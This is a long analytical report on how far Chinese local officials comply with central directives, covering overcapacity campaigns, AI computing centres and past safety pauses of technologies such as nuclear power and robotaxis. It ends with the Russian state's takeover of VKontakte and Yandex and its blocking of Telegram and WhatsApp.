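A data centre is harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine, but the officials best placed to notice one work for the county where it stands and may have helped to build it. Beijing relies on 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures (mostly cities), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships to carry out its orders, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025). Some central directives set firm deadlines, but most let local governments decide whether to take part and when.

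### What a factory is worth to a mayor

The Communist Party appoints, evaluates and promotes officials at every level. Each level mostly manages the one directly below it, so a county's party secretary has to please the city government rather than anyone in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *China's 'dying' companies* describes how superiors first judged local leaders on growth targets such as industrial output, then added social measures such as urban employment as unrest grew in the 1990s. A large factory helps local leaders do well on both the growth targets and the social measures.

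*Does Performance Matter* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) studied Chinese officials appointed between 1999 and 2007 and found that economic performance mattered more to the careers of officials at lower levels of government than at higher ones. If that still holds, the officials with the strongest reason to protect a local company are also the hardest for Beijing to monitor.

Local governments also have a reason to resist orders to close factories because they would lose tax revenue. China's largest single tax, value-added tax (VAT), is shared between the central government and the place where a company produces its goods, a system that Wang (2026) traces to a 1994 reform. Each side now gets half. Suppose a factory adds 100m yuan of value a year to goods it sells in China. At the standard rate of 13 percent, it owes 13m yuan, of which 6.5m stays with local governments. If the city closes the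 factory and customers switch to a competitor in another province, the 6.5m goes to local governments there instead. The city loses revenue, while Beijing loses almost nothing.

Local governments can't easily afford such losses because their income from land sales has fallen and Beijing caps their borrowing, as DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) explain in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*. They also cite research showing that city officials steer subsidies and tax breaks to large, loss-making companies, because a bankruptcy would threaten jobs and the officials' own promotions.

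### Which orders can officials ignore?

*Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) describes local officials who pressed villagers to pay taxes, practise birth control and accept cremation, but ignored rules against taking too much money from them or using force. Superiors could count births and tax receipts far more easily than they could measure officials' restraint. The end of mass campaigns had also removed a threat to local officials, because villagers no longer had regular occasions to denounce them.

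In a later comment, O'Brien considers the possibility that the system depends on officials ignoring many instructions, because the centre announces more ambitious policies than anyone could carry out. If so, an ignored order doesn't always show that the leaders are weak, since they may never have expected full compliance.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg offered a different explanation in *Policy Making in China*, their 1988 study of large energy projects. In their model of "fragmented authoritarianism", power below the top leaders is split among ministries and provinces, many of which have equal rank and cannot give each other binding orders. They have to bargain, and a project stalls or changes until they agree or the top leaders step in. A city's environmental bureau, for example, traditionally took professional guidance from the environment ministry but got its budget and staff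 from the mayor, who might want a polluting factory to stay open.

Selective implementation stems from local officials' motives, so harsher penalties or better inspections might fix it. When authority is fragmented, even an obedient official can fail to carry out an order to close a plant because they also have an order to raise output. The leaders then have to decide which order takes priority.

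### A simple compliance condition

The problem of motive fits into a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that superiors catch an official disobeying, *F* the penalty if they do, and *G* what the official's locality or career gains from disobeying. The official obeys when:

p × F > G

In a hypothetical case, an official gains 4 by disobeying an order and faces a penalty of 20 if caught. The official obeys only if the chance of getting caught is above 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2.

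| Situation | p | F | G | p × F | Does the official obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 2 | No |
| During a campaign | 0.6 | 20 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| After attention moves on | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Afterwards, with a harsher penalty | 0.1 | 50 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Afterwards, with a smaller gain | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

A campaign therefore works only while it lasts, unless it makes a change that is hard to reverse, such as demolishing a plant. If reopening the plant would cost 3, the gain from disobeying drops from 4 to 1, and even routine supervision is enough to keep it closed.

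The formula leaves out a lot. Officials who fear for their careers may obey at much lower odds of being caught than it implies. *G* also includes avoiding the penalty for missing a growth target. Raising *F* can also lower *p*. If a city's leaders share the blame for what their counties do, a harsher penalty gives them more reason to help the counties hide it.

### The steel and coal cuts

In February 2016 the State Council ordered the steel industry to cut 100m to 150m tonnes of annual capacity within five years. It also ordered the coal industry to close about 500m tonnes of capacity and merge another 500m into larger mines within three to five years. Officials soon reported that they were ahead of schedule, and by 2018 they said they had reached the 150m-tonne target for steel.

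| | Steel | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity cuts reported for 2016 | 65m tonnes | 290m tonnes |
| Output in 2015 | about 800m tonnes | about 3.7bn tonnes |
| Output in 2016 | about 810m tonnes | about 3.4bn tonnes |
| Output in 2020 | more than 1,050m tonnes | about 3.9bn tonnes |

Steel output could rise while capacity fell because many mills had been running well below their limits. Some of the cuts were also for show. NewsDay's *The new buzzword that's scaring China* reports that mills retired furnaces with great ceremony, sometimes blowing them up for television, though the furnaces were often obsolete. Greenpeace and the Chinese consultancy Custeel estimated in early 2017 that nearly three-quarters of the steel capacity cut in 2016 had already been idle. A local government that gives up an idle furnace gets credit for obeying and loses almost no tax revenue.

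Beijing also made disobedience more profitable. Caixin Global's *Tackling Involution* (2025) notes that the government combined the cuts with spending on cities and infrastructure, which uses a lot of steel. As prices recovered, every mill that stayed open was worth more to its city. Beijing had limited the number of days that coal mines could work, but when prices surged in 2016, Beijing itself relaxed the limit within months.

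The campaign did much better against illegal furnaces. Local governments had for years tolerated hundreds of small mills that melted scrap in cheap induction furnaces to make poor-quality steel. In late 2016 the State Council publicly punished provincial officials in Jiangsu and Hebei over illegal steelmaking, and by the middle of 2017 the government said it had eliminated about 140m tonnes of this capacity, nearly as much as the five-year target for cuts to legal capacity. Most of the illegal steel had been missing from official statistics, so some of the later rise in recorded output was legal mills taking over the illegal mills' customers.

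The Lowy Institute's *Too much of a good thing* says that the last serious attempt to deal with overcapacity faded around 2016. That seems a little early for steel, given the closures of 2017. The paper argues more convincingly that consolidating one industry does little about the underlying causes, since local governments still needed growth, jobs and VAT revenue. They soon found all three in newer industries.

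### The campaign against price wars

Beijing now complains of "involution", competition so intense that companies work harder for less and less profit. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of manufacturing finds that investment surged most in industries Beijing had labelled strategic, because local governments were eager to be seen supporting them. The "new three" industries (solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries) benefited disproportionately. Each province did what the leaders seemed to want, and together they built far more factories than were needed.

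After the Politburo vowed in July 2024 to stop vicious competition, the government began with the local causes. Rules that took effect that August forbade local governments to favour selected companies with tax breaks or subsidies. In December solar manufacturers signed a voluntary pact to control production. But Caixin Global's *China Intensifies War on Toxic Competition as Economy Suffers* (2025) recounts how the industry ministry condemned BYD, China's biggest maker of electric cars, for starting a new round of discounts in May 2025. The following month a front-page article in the *People's Daily* still listed solar and electric cars among the industries suffering from subsidy races and price wars. The five-year plan of March 2026 told officials to "comprehensively rectify" the problem.

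The car industry's profit margin fell from 4.3 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2025 and 3.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). In September it was 1.4 percent, the lowest monthly figure on record. Sales also fell. Retail sales in early October were 24 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026). In late November, with the market down 25 percent, Tesla extended its sales incentives to the end of December, according to Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%* (2026).

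Yet *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition* (Shu, 2026) reports that the price war was cooling by October as regulators tightened their oversight. The profit figures don't rule this out. Cui Dongshu, the head of the car industry association that Yicai Global cites, mainly blames price wars, but in Cui's figures revenue per vehicle rose 5.8 percent while costs rose 7 percent. Expensive metals and chips could reduce profits even without price cuts, although a shift towards more expensive models could also raise average revenue per vehicle and hide discounts.

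Whether weak producers closed is a better test of the campaign, and there is clearer evidence that local governments have stood in the way. The Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer reported in August 2026 that strong carmakers were expanding while weaker ones left their factories half-used. It also reported that local governments had attracted new plants with little regard for existing capacity, and that local protectionism was making it hard to dispose of old ones. Regulators in Beijing can see advertised discounts more easily than the many quiet ways a city can keep a carmaker in business.

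Beijing itself has reasons both for and against closures. RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) argues that China's wasteful competition also produces companies that can beat foreign rivals, so the leaders have little incentive to overhaul the system.

### When local officials do obey

Local governments have become more obedient under Xi. Luo and colleagues traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents from 2004 to 2020. A typical central policy reached about 10 prefectures before 2013 and nearly 30 afterwards, according to *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a summary of their paper by Stanford's SCCEI. Before 2013, officials who introduced new local policies were about 8 percent more likely to be promoted. After 2013, that advantage disappeared, and officials who adopted central policies faster and more completely gained a similar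 one.

Thirty prefectures is still less than a tenth of the total, though Beijing intends many policies for only some places. The study also relies on governments' own documents and annual reports. An official who wants credit for compliance can copy a directive and do little to carry it out, so the results are stronger evidence of a change in incentives than of a change in conduct.

Air pollution readings provide evidence of compliance that doesn't depend on official paperwork. In 2013 the State Council set targets for fine particles in the worst-affected regions, and told Beijing to cut its average to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre by 2017. The average fell from 89.5 in 2013 to 58 in 2017, and to about 30 by 2024. Favourable weather helped in some years, but can't explain a decline that lasted a decade.

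The government had raised the chance of catching officials who cheated by replacing local pollution readings with automatic monitors that send data straight to the central authorities. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in a 2022 study that reported levels of coarser particles rose by 35 percent as soon as a city's monitors became automatic, which implies that local officials had been understating them. Between 2015 and 2017 central inspectors also visited every province, and the government disciplined roughly 18,000 people.

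The blunt factory shutdowns of the same years faded within months, but the monitors stayed and kept *p* high after the inspectors left. Beijing also subsidized households and factories that switched from coal to gas or electricity. Officials went too far in the winter of 2017, when they removed coal stoves from villages that had no gas supply yet and left some people without heating.

Obeying the centre also has an economic cost. Luo and colleagues find that industrial policies from the centre suit local conditions 18 to 22 percent less well than locally made ones, and estimate the lost industrial output at about 400bn yuan (roughly $56bn). For example, one directive pushed wind farms into provinces with little wind.

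### How provinces and cities treat AI

Chinese provinces and cities have competed to become AI hubs since the national AI plan of 2017, and central policy keeps encouraging them. In December 2023 the planning commission promoted "compute vouchers", which local governments use to pay part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that the vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost. Most are worth up to $200,000, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered as much as $1.1m. A national AI investment fund of 60bn yuan (about $8bn) generally expects provinces that want its money to contribute some of their own.

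Many local plans look alike. *500 AI Computing Centres Nationwide* (Liu Xihe, 2026) reports that 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities name AI in their latest five-year plans. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that Anhui province's plan openly gives competition with other regions as the reason for its AI investments. Competition has also spread to towns and counties. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes some of them winning data centres that big cities wanted, and one county in Shandong planned a computing centre worth 1.5bn yuan (about $210m).

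By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Yet customers used only 36.8 percent of the computing time available in 2025. The research arm of Inspur, a server maker, puts average use at about 30 percent. Liu Xihe blames this on superiors judging local officials by the money invested, the number of server racks and the theoretical computing power, measures on which an empty data centre scores as well as a full one.

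Such figures need careful reading because "utilization" has at least five meanings, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, from the share of racks with any equipment in them to the share of computing power that paying customers use. Guancha also rejects the idea that China has too much computing power. Advanced chips in well-run clusters remain scarce, and Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any of the company's advanced chips are idle. Much of the surplus is in small or badly connected clusters that are of little use for training large models.

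A data centre is also a poor substitute for a car factory. Sheng, Wang and Long (2026) write in *Local Governments Should Not Favour AI Investment over Consumption* that a centre with a thousand chips employs only a few dozen people once running, and that the chips lose their value within a few years. They think many local governments hope AI will replace property as a source of growth. They propose stopping approvals for new centres in places with low utilization, cutting those places' borrowing quotas and rewarding officials who cancel bad projects. In the formula, this would raise the penalty for building an unneeded centre and reduce the gain.

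Xi complained about the duplication in July 2025, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, but the building continued. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that an official party publication again warned of data centres without enough demand in November 2026.

But not all of this is disobedience. The five-year plan that Beijing approved eight months after Xi's complaint mentions AI more than fifty times. By June 2026 the central government was drafting its own plan for a national data-centre network costing about $295bn (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). A mayor who hears both messages can reasonably conclude that building too much is less risky than building too little. Some local investments have also paid off. Guizhou, a poor province with cheap hydropower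 and a mild climate, specialized in data centres and found customers for them.

These officials would find an order to restrain AI for safety harder to follow than a warning about waste. The China Media Project argues that provinces have a long record of overriding safety rules for growth, and fears they will do the same with AI. Its example is a self-driving test car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan in late 2025, months after the company behind it was founded. The accident shows that the company was rushing, but not that local officials waived any rule for it.

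The 500 centres include idle ones, and if only a minority of China's clusters can train a frontier model, Beijing would need far fewer local governments to cooperate than that total suggests. But the cities with the best clusters and laboratories, such as Hangzhou, would lose the most by complying.

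## Has China ever paused a technology it prized because it was dangerous?

China's inland provinces once wanted nuclear power stations much as they now want data centres. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reports that at least seven had applied to host one before March 2011. A county can plan a computing centre by itself, but a reactor needs the State Council's approval, which inland provinces seem to have been waiting for ever since.

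Officials acted against the platforms and tutoring companies over debt, market power and the cost of raising children. Nuclear reactors, high-speed trains, gene editing and self-driving cars, by contrast, can injure or kill people, and China's leaders had high hopes for all four.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Before 2011, China was building nuclear reactors at a pace of nearly 70 a decade. According to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, the country was on course to have 40 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2015, five years ahead of plan. A typical reactor supplies about 1 GW.

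On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Beijing first said the disaster would not affect its nuclear plans, as ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster* reports. But on 16 March the State Council, chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, suspended approvals of new plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. China's existing reactors kept running, and work continued on the 25 units that already had approval, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. Germany, by contrast, set out to close its reactors.

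The freeze was supposed to last until the government had a new safety plan. By the end of 2011 the nuclear regulator had submitted one, along with an inspection report that found no major violations. In February 2012 the State Council approved neither document and asked for changes, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes as a surprise. The council accepted both a few months later but did not let approvals resume until 24 October 2012, 19 months after the freeze began. If ministers had wanted only to calm the public, they could have used the good inspection report to end the freeze in February.

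Approvals also resumed on stricter terms. New plants had to meet "third-generation" safety standards, the most recent at the time. Officials had talked of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, but the State Council now promised only a "small number", all on the coast. AFP's *China lifts ban on new nuke plants* names three inland projects that the decision was likely to halt, in Jiangxi, Hubei and Hunan provinces.

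The State Council's statement barred inland plants only until 2015, and a national energy plan of November 2014 called for studies of inland sites. Yet the eight additional reactors the State Council approved on 31 July 2026 were all in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026). The restriction seems to have lasted more than a decade beyond its official end.

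On the coast, construction has more than recovered. *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026) reports that the government has approved 49 reactors since 2022, or more than ten a year. China was building roughly seven a year before Fukushima, and officials planned six to eight a year from 2016.

At that earlier pace, 19 months without approvals would have held up about 11 reactors. The longer-term effect is harder to estimate. China missed its targets of 58 GW by 2020 and 70 GW by 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026). The 2030 goal of 110 GW is 76 percent above the level at the end of 2025, which implies about 62 GW at that time. The loss of the inland sites probably explains part of the shortfall, but the first third-generation plants also took much longer to build than expected.

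### High-speed rail after Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train near the eastern city of Wenzhou hit another that had stopped on the track, killing 40 people and injuring about 200. VOA's *China Orders Halt to New Rail Projects as Wreck Probe Continues* (2011) reports that even official media criticized the government, which fired several senior railway officials and apologized.

Eighteen days after the crash, the State Council suspended approvals of new railway projects and ordered safety checks on the whole high-speed network. China Briefing's *After Wenzhou Train Wreck, China to Implement Universal Slowdown* reports that trains designed for 350 km/h would run at 300, those designed for 250 at 200, and trains on lines upgraded to 200 would slow to 160. Ticket prices fell to match. Manufacturers also stopped making some bullet trains.

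The slowdown had begun before the crash. In February the government had sacked the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, in a corruption investigation. Liu had boasted of trains that could reach 380 km/h. Shine's *High-speed railways to slow down* reports that his successor, Sheng Guangzu, pressed for lower speeds from the start. Sheng made the first cuts in April, and when the showcase line between Beijing and Shanghai opened in June, its trains ran at 300 km/h. The crash made it much easier for him to extend a policy that the industry had resisted.

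There had been good reasons to worry. China Brief (2011) reports that a German expert wanted the drivers of China's first 350 km/h train to have two to three months of intensive training, but they had orders to finish sooner so that field tests could start on time. Passengers could see that the trains were slower, but the speed cuts did not address the cause of the crash. A government inquiry later blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management.

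Before the crash, China had planned to spend 2.8trn yuan (over $400bn) on the network by 2015. Railway investment fell by about 30 percent in 2011 and did not get back near its earlier level until 2014. The railway ministry was also deep in debt, so safety explains only some of the fall. In September 2017, six years after the cut, trains began running at 350 km/h between Beijing and Shanghai.

### He Jiankui and gene-edited babies

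In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. He had altered the DNA of human embryos to try to protect the children from HIV. The authorities opened an investigation at once. A third gene-edited child was born before He was sentenced. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3m yuan ($430,000) and gave two colleagues shorter sentences, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019).

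The court found that He Jiankui had forged approvals from ethics review boards to recruit couples. The trial was closed to the public, according to press reports collected in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, so outsiders have only the court's version of what the three defendants did.

China did not pause an industry in this case. The court found that the defendants had knowingly broken existing regulations, and no large company or local budget depended on their work. The regulations also failed to stop the work, and the authorities acted only once the births were public.

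The charge was "illegal medical practice", which applied because none of the three was qualified to work as a doctor. Prosecutors might have struggled to use it against a licensed fertility specialist for the same experiment. China's legislature closed this gap by amending the criminal law. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. National ethics guidelines issued in July 2024 also rule out clinical use of embryo editing for now, but allow laboratory research under conditions. China therefore criminalized one use of gene editing and kept developing the others.

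### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a popular electric car, crashed and killed three people. The car had been steering itself on a motorway under the driver's supervision. It warned of an obstacle and the driver took over, but seconds later it hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h.

On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry, MIIT, called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and their suppliers. According to a transcript of the meeting seen by Reuters and described in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads* (2025), companies could no longer use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" in advertisements for such systems. They also needed official approval before updating the systems' software remotely in cars they had already sold. According to The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech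 weeks after fatal crash* (2025), officials also banned self-parking with nobody in the car and customer test drives of unfinished products.

Some of this was already policy. MIIT and the market regulator, SAMR, issued a notice on software updates on 25 February, a month before the accident, partly because they thought carmakers were using hasty updates to fix defective products. As with the trains, the crash seems to have led officials to tighten restrictions they had already begun to impose.

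Xiaomi's shares fell nearly 5 percent when it published details of the crash. Its weekly deliveries dropped from 7,200 in late April to 5,200 in mid-May, although Fortune (2025) notes that buyers were also angry about a misleading description of one model's bonnet. The wider industry lost little. By mid-2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). The mandatory standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash, and covers how the systems behave, what data they record and how carmakers instruct drivers.

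The advertising rules may not have worked well. In July 2026 MIIT held another meeting with carmakers and again told them not to exaggerate, according to a newspaper published by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026).

### The robotaxi freezes

Regulators have twice stopped the expansion of robotaxis, or driverless taxis. In 2024 residents of Wuhan protested that Baidu's robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. To calm them, regulators froze new permits for several months from late that year.

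On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's roads. Police reported no injuries, but other vehicles rear-ended some of the stalled cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to Phoenix Technology's *Apollo Go's Hundred Days Stranded in Wuhan* (2026). It attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered an emergency rule that made each car stop where it was. Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July.

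In April MIIT and two other agencies summoned officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. Regulators also stopped issuing licences, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, its biggest fully driverless market, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said they were operating normally elsewhere.

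The national review ended in late June. Licences were available again in some cities by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), so the freeze lasted about three months. In August passengers could hail Baidu's cars in some of Wuhan's suburbs, though FintecDaily's *Apollo Go Cars Can Be Hailed Again in Parts of Wuhan* (2026) found that some customers waited a long time without getting one. By October the carmaker Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou.

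A mandatory standard for automated driving followed in August 2026. Its final draft required cars to cope on their own when the connection fails or remote helpers can't respond, which Baidu's cars apparently could not do. But the standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, so it may well have been coming anyway. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 July 2027. That is nearly a year after companies began getting licences again.

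### Do the cases follow a pattern?

It is tempting to see the same sequence each time: a visible accident, a quick pause and a return under new rules.

| | Time from trigger to action | Who acted | Length of the restraint | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5 days | State Council | 19 months on the coast, apparently 15 years and counting inland | Operating reactors and 25 under construction |
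| High-speed rail | 18 days | State Council and railway ministry | Six years for the top speed | Services at lower speeds |
| Embryo editing | Investigation at once, sentence after 13 months | Shenzhen court, then the legislature | Permanent for use in pregnancy | Laboratory research |
| Driver assistance | 18 days | MIIT | Still in force | Sales of cars with the systems |
| Robotaxis, 2026 | Under a month | MIIT and two other agencies | About three months | Services outside Wuhan |

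Nuclear power fits the sequence best, even though the accident happened in another country. Robotaxis fit fairly well, although licensing resumed before the new rules applied. The other three fit less well. Sheng was slowing the trains months before the Wenzhou crash, carmakers never had to stop selling driver assistance, and He Jiankui's experiment became a scandal without any known accident.

A more reliable pattern is that officials restricted growth and left most existing activity alone. This helps explain why they could act quickly, since withholding permits takes no inspectors and leaves companies most of their income. Closing 13 working reactors would have immediately cut off electricity and revenue. Restricting growth makes sense if new projects are the main source of danger, but it would do little about a fault in equipment already in use.

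The length of a pause may depend on foreign competition as well as danger. China had no close rival in nuclear construction in 2011, whereas its robotaxi companies are racing the American company Waymo. Bloomberg's reporters read the return of licences as a sign that the race was a priority again. However, Fukushima was a much worse accident than a traffic jam in Wuhan, so these two cases can't show how much the competition mattered.

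Chinese officials sometimes act before anyone is hurt. They cut train speeds in April 2011 and issued a software notice in February 2025, both before the crashes that drew attention to them. But both measures were mild, and officials imposed much broader limits after people died. The 2024 robotaxi freeze followed public protests, not an accident. Leaders did not freeze a technology they prized because of private warnings from experts in any of these cases, though such a freeze might never have become public.

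Each of the freezes followed something the public could see, though it was not always an accident in China, or even an injury. A danger that appears first in a company's confidential tests, as some risks from frontier AI might, would put much less pressure on leaders to order a pause. If the first accident were also the worst, a pause afterwards would come too late.

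## How much control does the Russian state have over its technology firms?

Chinese regulators could freeze robotaxis easily because the cars, the companies and most of the engineers were in China. Russia's government started from a weaker position because the country's leading internet company, Yandex, had a Dutch parent company and mostly foreign shareholders, and Russians used messaging apps run from abroad. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that the Russian internet developed free of government control for two decades and that Vladimir Putin built no equivalent of China's national firewall. The state has since gained firm control of the big domestic companies but has found it much harder to control what Russians do online.

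### How VKontakte and Yandex changed hands

Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006. In April 2013 investigators searched its offices over a traffic accident that they blamed on Durov, and the same month an investment fund bought his co-founders' 48 percent. That December the FSB, the domestic security service, demanded personal data on the organizers of Ukraine's protest movement. Durov refused. He sold his 12 percent around that time, lost his job as chief executive in April 2014 and left Russia. By September Mail.ru, the internet group of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, owned the whole network.

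Mail.ru renamed itself VK in 2021. In December of that year Usmanov's holding company sold its stake to firms close to the state, including the insurer Sogaz, which has ties to Putin's friend Yury Kovalchuk. VK's new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father Sergei is one of Putin's most senior aides. The state put pressure on the founder, and buyers who needed the Kremlin's goodwill took over the company, so the state did not have to nationalize it.

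Yandex held out for longer. By 2008 its influence and its plans to list shares in America had alarmed the Kremlin, according to The Bell's *Yandex*. The state bank Sberbank then received a golden share that let it block any major change of ownership. In 2019 a member of parliament proposed capping foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20 percent, and Yandex's shares fell sharply. The sponsor withdrew the bill after Yandex agreed to give the veto to a new body, which could also stop deals that involved Russians' personal data or supposedly threatened national security. Yandex's golden share mainly guarded against unwanted buyers, whereas China's golden shares often give the state a say over content.

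After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, wanted to leave. Foreign owners needed the government's approval to sell Russian assets, and had to sell them for at most half their market price. In February 2024, after about 18 months of talks with the Kremlin, Yandex's Dutch parent agreed to sell the Russian business for 475bn roubles ($5.2bn). Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles* puts the parent's recent market value at $10.2bn. Daily Sabah's *Dutch Yandex NV agrees to sale of Russian assets in $5.2B deal* puts it at close to $30bn in late 2021, so the buyers paid about a sixth of the group's pre-war value.

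The buyers were Yandex's managers and four financial investors, one of them a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil. They bought through a closed investment fund, which under Russian law can keep its ultimate owners secret. The Bell thinks one little-known investor probably represents Kovalchuk, who could not take part openly because of sanctions. Sources in Meduza's *Yandex parent company announces $5.2 billion deal to sell Russian assets* (2024) also name Kovalchuk as the most likely eventual owner. Sergei Kiriyenko oversaw the search for buyers, so the same small circle was involved in both companies.

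### Why the first Telegram block failed

Durov had meanwhile built Telegram, a messaging app he ran from outside Russia. A 2016 law required such services to give the FSB the means to decrypt messages. Telegram refused, and in April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block it.

Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, used a crude method to block Telegram. It listed the IP addresses of Telegram's servers, and internet providers refused to connect anyone to them. Telegram moved to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's cloud services and sent those addresses to its users' phones. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of cloud addresses. Within days it had blocked more than 15 million addresses, and the peak was probably close to 20 million. Nearly all of them belonged to other customers, so online shops, games and banking services stopped working, while Telegram mostly kept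 running.

Officials also asked Apple and Google to remove Telegram from their app stores, but both refused, according to *Blocking of Telegram in Russia*. Many officials kept using Telegram throughout the ban, which the government lifted on 18 June 2020 after Telegram agreed to help with investigations into extremism.

In September 2021, however, Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. The state was able to pressure people inside the country long before it could filter traffic to cloud services.

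### Filtering inside the networks

A 2019 law gave Roskomnadzor a much better tool. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026) explains that every telecoms operator had to install filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials as TSPU, which the regulator controls centrally. The equipment examines the data on the operator's lines and can recognize a service by features of its traffic, such as the name of the site a phone requests when it opens a connection. It can then block or slow that service alone, so Amazon's other customers can stay online even if they share an address with the target.

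ACF, which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded, says Russia now has thousands of these filtering points inside providers' networks. By buying this hardware, the government gained what Mann calls infrastructural power.

The first big test came in March 2021, when Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter to make the company delete posts. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes how researchers sent recorded Twitter traffic through eight connections in Russia, then sent the same data scrambled so that filters could not recognize it. Seven of the eight connections slowed the recognizable version to about 130 to 150 kilobits a second, a speed at which a one-megabyte photo takes about a minute to load. The early filter also slowed microsoft.com by mistake, because the address contains "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening domain.

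In 2024 Roskomnadzor began slowing YouTube, which was far more popular in Russia than Twitter. By December, Russian traffic to YouTube had fallen to about a fifth of its former level, according to Google's data. The true fall was smaller, because viewers using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a server elsewhere, appear to be in another country.

The regulator restricted messaging apps gradually. In August 2025 it blocked voice and video calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, citing phone scams. On 10 February 2026 it confirmed that it was slowing Telegram, and two days later it announced a block on WhatsApp. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, reports that in early April only 5 percent of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN succeeded.

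### Who still uses Telegram and WhatsApp?

The government wanted people to move to MAX, a messenger that VK launched in 2025 and that manufacturers must install on new phones. MAX lacks the end-to-end encryption that would stop VK from reading messages. In July 2026 the main mobile operators stopped charging for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

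The figures below are in millions of users and come from two research companies. *Max Overtakes Telegram in Reach* (Proskura, 2026) gives Mediascope's June figures, and *WhatsApp's Russian Audience Jumps for the First Time since the Blocking Began* (CNews, 2026) gives the others. The January figures also appear to be Mediascope's.

| | MAX | Telegram | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, monthly | – | 96.0 | 89.4 |
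| June 2026, monthly | 86.2 | 75.7 | 63.5 |
| June 2026, daily | 69 | 35.4 | 23.6 |
| September 2025, monthly, Android only (Digital Budget) | – | 91 | 82 |
| September 2026, monthly, Android only (Digital Budget) | – | 114 | 57.9 |

Mediascope and Digital Budget both report that WhatsApp lost about 29 percent of its monthly users, but Mediascope shows Telegram's audience falling by a fifth while Digital Budget shows it growing by a quarter. Mediascope's figures look more plausible, because Digital Budget's would mean that 114 million people use Telegram on Android in a country of about 146 million, including small children and iPhone owners. Digital Budget may be counting devices rather than people, and many Russians now carry two phones, one of them just for MAX.

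MAX has done better than its critics expected. In April OSW wrote that it had failed to gain popularity despite 107 million registrations, but by June its daily audience was nearly twice Telegram's. Vedomosti's *Max's Daily Audience Passes 90 Million* (2026) reports that the company announced more than 90 million daily users in October. That would be an increase of over 20 million since June, during months when new users could no longer get MAX from the main app stores. The company may therefore be counting more generously than Mediascope.

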